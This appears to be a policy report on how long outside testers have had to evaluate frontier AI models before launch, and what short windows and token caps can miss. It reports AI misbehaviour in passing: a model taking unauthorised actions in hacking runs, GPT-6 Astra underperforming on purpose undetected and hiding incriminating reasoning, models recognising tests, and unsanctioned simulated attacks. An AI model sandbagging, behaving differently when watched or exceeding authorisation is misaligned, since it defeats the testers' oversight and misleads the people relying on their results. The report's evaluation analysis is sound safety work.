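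### Where the days go

Testers first need tasks hard enough to challenge the model. They can write many of these before access opens, as AISI does, but the tasks may be too easy for a new model. METR rates models by the length of the software tasks they can finish, measured in the time a skilled person would need. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even its expanded set of tasks as "nearly saturated", meaning the strongest models solved almost everything in it. Testers cannot use a saturated test to distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. METR had to design longer tasks, and testers who discovered a week before launch that their tasks were too easy would have little chance of doing the same in time.

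Elicitation takes up many of the remaining days. When an agent fails a task, testers have to read the transcript of what it wrote and did to see whether a tool broke or the instructions were unclear. Then they fix any fault and run the task again. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that longer access lets evaluators design tests for the particular model, debug them and repeat them, which should help them miss fewer dangerous abilities and overstate fewer harmless ones.

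Longer tests also require more staff time from the developer to oversee the outside testers, and may delay its launch. But a lab can shorten testing by giving testers more access. For example, if they can read the model's reasoning, they can tell more quickly whether it refused a task or was unable to do it. Testers may learn more from a week with a model without safeguards and its reasoning than from a month with the public product.

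Retesting comes at the end, so it loses time first when the schedule is short. After testers report a flaw, the developer has to reproduce it, fix it and give them a new version to attack. AISI could not complete this retest for GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said that other outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had verified.

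### What a clean result can rule out

Statisticians have a shortcut, the rule of three, for judging a test that finds no failures. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, testers set this chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

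Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 runs without a failure, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, which could still mean up to about 10,000 failures in a million similar requests.

Testers can get 300 answers to short questions in an afternoon. Long hacking tasks are much more demanding, because one attempt may use 50 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The last column of the table below assumes that the developer lets testers use a million tokens a minute.

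| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Tokens, at 50 million a run | Days of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1.5 billion | 1 |
| 300 | 1% | 15 billion | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150 billion | 104 |

Testers can run many attempts in parallel, so a developer could shorten these times by allowing more traffic. With ten times the capacity, 3,000 runs would take ten days. Too little computing power can therefore limit repeated runs as much as too few days.

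AISI's accident in July 2026 shows how easily a small sample can miss a serious problem. Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in nine of its 43 runs at the hacking challenge, or about 21%. If that was the true rate, a tester who ran the challenge five times would have had a 31% chance of seeing no unauthorised action. The tester would have needed 13 runs to bring that chance below 5%, or about 300 if the behaviour appeared in only one run in a hundred.

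The rule also assumes that the test runs resemble real use. Three hundred attempts at one challenge provide little evidence about a different challenge, and an attacker will keep looking for a request that works instead of picking one at random. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar warning that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable across settings.

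### How the computing budget changes the score

Testers usually cap the number of tokens an agent can use on a task, partly to save time and money. AISI raised those caps and reported the results in *More compute, more capability* in July 2026. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks in its set of narrow hacking tests only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks needed up to 50 million. A tester who set a lower cap would have recorded that the model could not do them.

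The effect was larger on AISI's headline measure, the "80% time horizon", which is the length of task, measured in a human expert's time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly two hours to 14 hours. Among models released over the previous year, the upward trend in time horizons was also about 60% steeper at the higher budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

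A token cap affects the longest tasks most. In hacking and software engineering, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a person would need. A one-hour task takes millions of tokens, and a week's work takes billions. One of AISI's simulated networks, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours to attack, and no model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

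AISI had known that its usual cap of 2.5 million tokens understated what models could do. It kept the cap because without it models succeeded so often that the institute could no longer calculate a time horizon, and because a common limit made models comparable. The cap is reasonable for tracking progress from year to year but poor for deciding whether a model is safe to release, since a determined attacker can use more tokens.

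A tight deadline gives testers a reason to set low caps on the length of each attempt. They can run several short attempts at once, but extra computers do little to speed up a single long attempt, because each step depends on the one before. If a long attempt fails for a trivial reason after a day, the testers have also lost a day of their limited time.

The problem is smaller in some fields. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model AISI tried stopped improving within the usual computing budget. More computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code to see whether it works. A one-week test of a model's medical answers may therefore miss much less than a one-week test of its hacking.

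### How long testers have had

Developers and evaluators rarely publish the exact length of a test. The fullest list comes from miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post that covers models up to April 2026. Its author compiled it with Claude Opus 4.6, spot-checked it and advised readers to consult the original documents, so a single entry could be wrong. These are the clearest cases:

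| Model | Launch | Tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks (accounts differ) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | A week at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
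| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests biological risks | 8 days |

The American institute had one week to test each of the two Claude Opus models. For Opus 4.5, that week included at least two or three days of attacks on the model.

The clearest sign that a short window damaged a test also comes from Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, received a first version of the model on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, ahead of a launch on 5 February. Apollo concluded that it would need new experiments that would take significant time, so it gave no formal assessment. An evaluator willing to rely on its existing tests would have produced a report, and readers might not have realized how uninformative it was.

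The figures do not show a steady decline in testing time. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days in 2024 to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks. AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell to three working days for Opus 4.6, but Anthropic later wrote that AISI and others had attacked Fable 5's safeguards "in the weeks" before its June launch, which suggests a longer test. OpenAI's outside testers had about two and a half months with GPT-4o before its release in May 2024, but that period covers a whole programme in which many people tried successive versions of the model, and nobody has published how long each of them had. Comparing it with one evaluator's week with a nearly finished model would wrongly suggest that testing time had collapsed.

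Labs that publish dates may also differ from labs that don't. The safest reading is that testing windows have been short since records began, and have varied by lab, model and tester.

The tests in the table are short by the field's own standards. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, describes the same period as often necessary for substantially new systems. None of the tests lasted that long. METR's test of GPT-5 came closest. METR received the model four weeks before release and spent three weeks actively working on it.

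A testing window of the same length may also reveal less each year. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every five months or so, testers need longer runs and harder tasks to find the models' limits. Eight days with GPT-5.5 would then cover a smaller share of its abilities than eight days with Opus 4.5 did, unless the testers' tools had improved as fast as the models.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

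Nobody has run an experiment that gives some AI testers a week and others a month with the same model. The closest evidence from another field concerns the FDA. A 1992 law let the agency collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency promised to decide on most applications within six months for priority drugs and 12 months (later 10) for others. If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars that paid for staff.

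In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. KFF Health News reported in *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* that the FDA disputed the data, and that Carpenter conceded he could point to no single drug for which two more months would have made a difference. In July 2008 the researchers released a revised analysis that still found the link, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

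In a later, longer study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) first checked whether the deadlines changed the FDA's behaviour, using 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. The deadlines clearly did. Once the six-month limit applied, a priority drug still under review was eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. Before the law, approvals had not bunched in the sixth month.

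The researchers then followed 337 drugs submitted from 1993 onwards. They compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with the rest, allowing for the disease, the year, the drug's novelty and the company's experience.

| Later problem | Odds compared with other drugs | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 times | Yes |
| New "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a label | 3.27 times | Yes |
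| A dosage form taken off the market | 1.54 times | No |

These are ratios of odds, which slightly overstate the difference in risk. If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, odds 6.92 times as high would mean a withdrawal rate of about 12%. Carpenter and colleagues suspected that the harm arose late in the review, when officials settle the label's warnings and the plans for managing risks. Officials under pressure may have given this work too little attention.

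The finding is still in dispute. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, reanalysed the 2012 results. Clark Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also responded to the first study, so the critics had a stake in the dispute. They reported clear errors in the data and important factors omitted from the original analysis. After they corrected both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Withdrawals are rare, so a few miscoded cases in a sample of 337 drugs could change the result substantially.

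Other evidence suggests that rushing does have some effect. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, looked at drugs approved in December, when regulators seem to hurry to finish pending work although no rule requires it. In the United States, December accounted for 15% of approvals, almost twice what an even spread across the year would give. Drugs approved that month later had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs. Companies' timing of their applications did not seem to explain the pattern, because drugs that were merely due for a decision in December had no more reports than others.

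Cohen and colleagues relied on reports of side effects, and the number of reports depends partly on how many people take a drug. Their American results held up, however, when they adjusted for market size. They also pointed out that faster review could benefit patients overall if regulators are usually too cautious.

The drug studies make it plausible that a deadline lowers the quality of a safety review, but they do not reliably show by how much. They also concern officials with the power to approve products, which AISI and CAISI lack. The labs may be a closer parallel to those officials. A company chooses its own launch date, as regulators choose to clear pending work by the end of the year, and its managers decide in the final days whether a fix is good enough.

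### Faster tests and familiar models

Automation is the best reason to think short windows matter less than they used to. Testers can prepare thousands of questions in advance, start running them within minutes of receiving a model and use another model to grade the answers. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that stops a test when its estimate is precise or stable enough and shifts the saved computing power to where the uncertainty is greater. This can free several days for harder work.

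Automation helps less with rare failures. Even when a test has run for an hour without failures, the rule of three still applies, so testers need to decide in advance how low a failure rate they want to rule out. Automation can also leave people out of the work where they are most useful. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews AI releases at length, complained in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* that most of the system card consisted of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. A grader built from the same model may miss the same things as the model it grades.

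Testing can also take less time when a new model adds little to what an earlier one could do, as many do. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic reasons that the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Charnock and colleagues consider the most limited form of outside access suitable for a minor update.

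This makes sense as a way to ration testers' time. Mowshowitz noted that even Anthropic was releasing models a month or two apart, so a full 30-day test of each one would take up at least half the time between launches. But models with similar abilities can behave differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model does not advance the company's frontier, yet rates its alignment risk as higher than that of earlier Sonnet models, though still very low. AISI reported in September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than OpenAI's previous models had.

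A short confirmatory test is therefore reasonable for a familiar model, as long as testers can ask for more time if the model does something unexpected. Under a voluntary agreement, the lab decides whether to give them that time.

### What extra time does not fix

Some models can tell when they are being tested. Anthropic's own analysis suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 could often distinguish a test from real use without saying so, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, repeating the test 3,000 times will give a precise estimate of its failure rate in tests, but its failure rate among customers could be quite different.

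A model may also hide what it can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when researchers pushed it to do so. Astra was also better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. These were adversarial experiments, so they do not show that Astra held back in AISI's tests. But they mean that a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than it was when models revealed more in their written reasoning. More time would help testers build more realistic tests, but they cannot be sure that they have succeeded.

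Developers also keep changing a model after testers have seen it. METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5 than the one customers received, AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio examined two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. Starting earlier can make this worse, because a tester who receives a model eight weeks before launch has time for a thorough study, but the developer also has eight weeks to retrain it. The remedy is to reserve time for checking the final version and to have the developer tell testers what has changed.

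A test before public release also comes too late for dangers that arise inside the lab, as the attack on Hugging Face did. Employees and automated agents may use a model for months before customers do. METR pointed out in its report on GPT-5 that some of the most serious threats can occur before launch, for example if a developer uses a model to speed up its own research and loses control of it.

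METR has tried assessing these risks without tying the work to a launch. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which it assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. Meta took part, although it still had no agreement with CAISI months later. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls regular assessments of a whole company "much more promising" for judging misalignment than testing a single model at the point of release. METR has an interest in that conclusion because it carries out the assessments. But even a longer testing window before launch would not cover the months before the window opens.

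### What fits into 30 days

The 30 days in EO 14409 contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so a lab that gave testers the whole period would barely meet the European and AEF-1 benchmarks. The table below assumes testers have prepared in advance and receive an unprotected version of the model on the first day.

| Work | Possible in 30 days? |
|---|---|
| Automated tests across many fields | Yes, with time to repeat them |
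| Expert attacks on the safeguards | Yes |
| A repair and a second round of attacks | Probably, if testers report the flaw by about the middle of the window |
| 300 long hacking runs | Yes, with enough computing power |
| 3,000 long hacking runs | Only with unusually generous capacity |
| A study with human volunteers | Perhaps, if recruitment is finished beforehand |
| New tasks for an ability nobody expected | Doubtful |
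| Proof that the model behaves the same outside tests | No |
| Dangers from earlier use inside the lab | No |

Extra testing time helps most in the first few weeks. With 20 working days instead of three, testers can investigate odd results and check at least one fix. Going from 30 days to 60 would help less in many areas. If testers used the extra month to go from 300 runs without a failure to 600, they would lower the highest plausible failure rate only from 1% to 0.5%. A longer period would help more for a model with a new kind of ability, because testers would have to design the tests as well as run them.

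These results came with full cooperation, since the order sets no minimum testing time. Any further time would have to come from the period between the release to trusted partners and the public release, when testers could keep working while relatively few people had the model. OpenAI left little time for this with Astra in September 2026. It gave a limited set of organisations access first and planned to release the model to paying ChatGPT users within days, according to The Next Web (2026).
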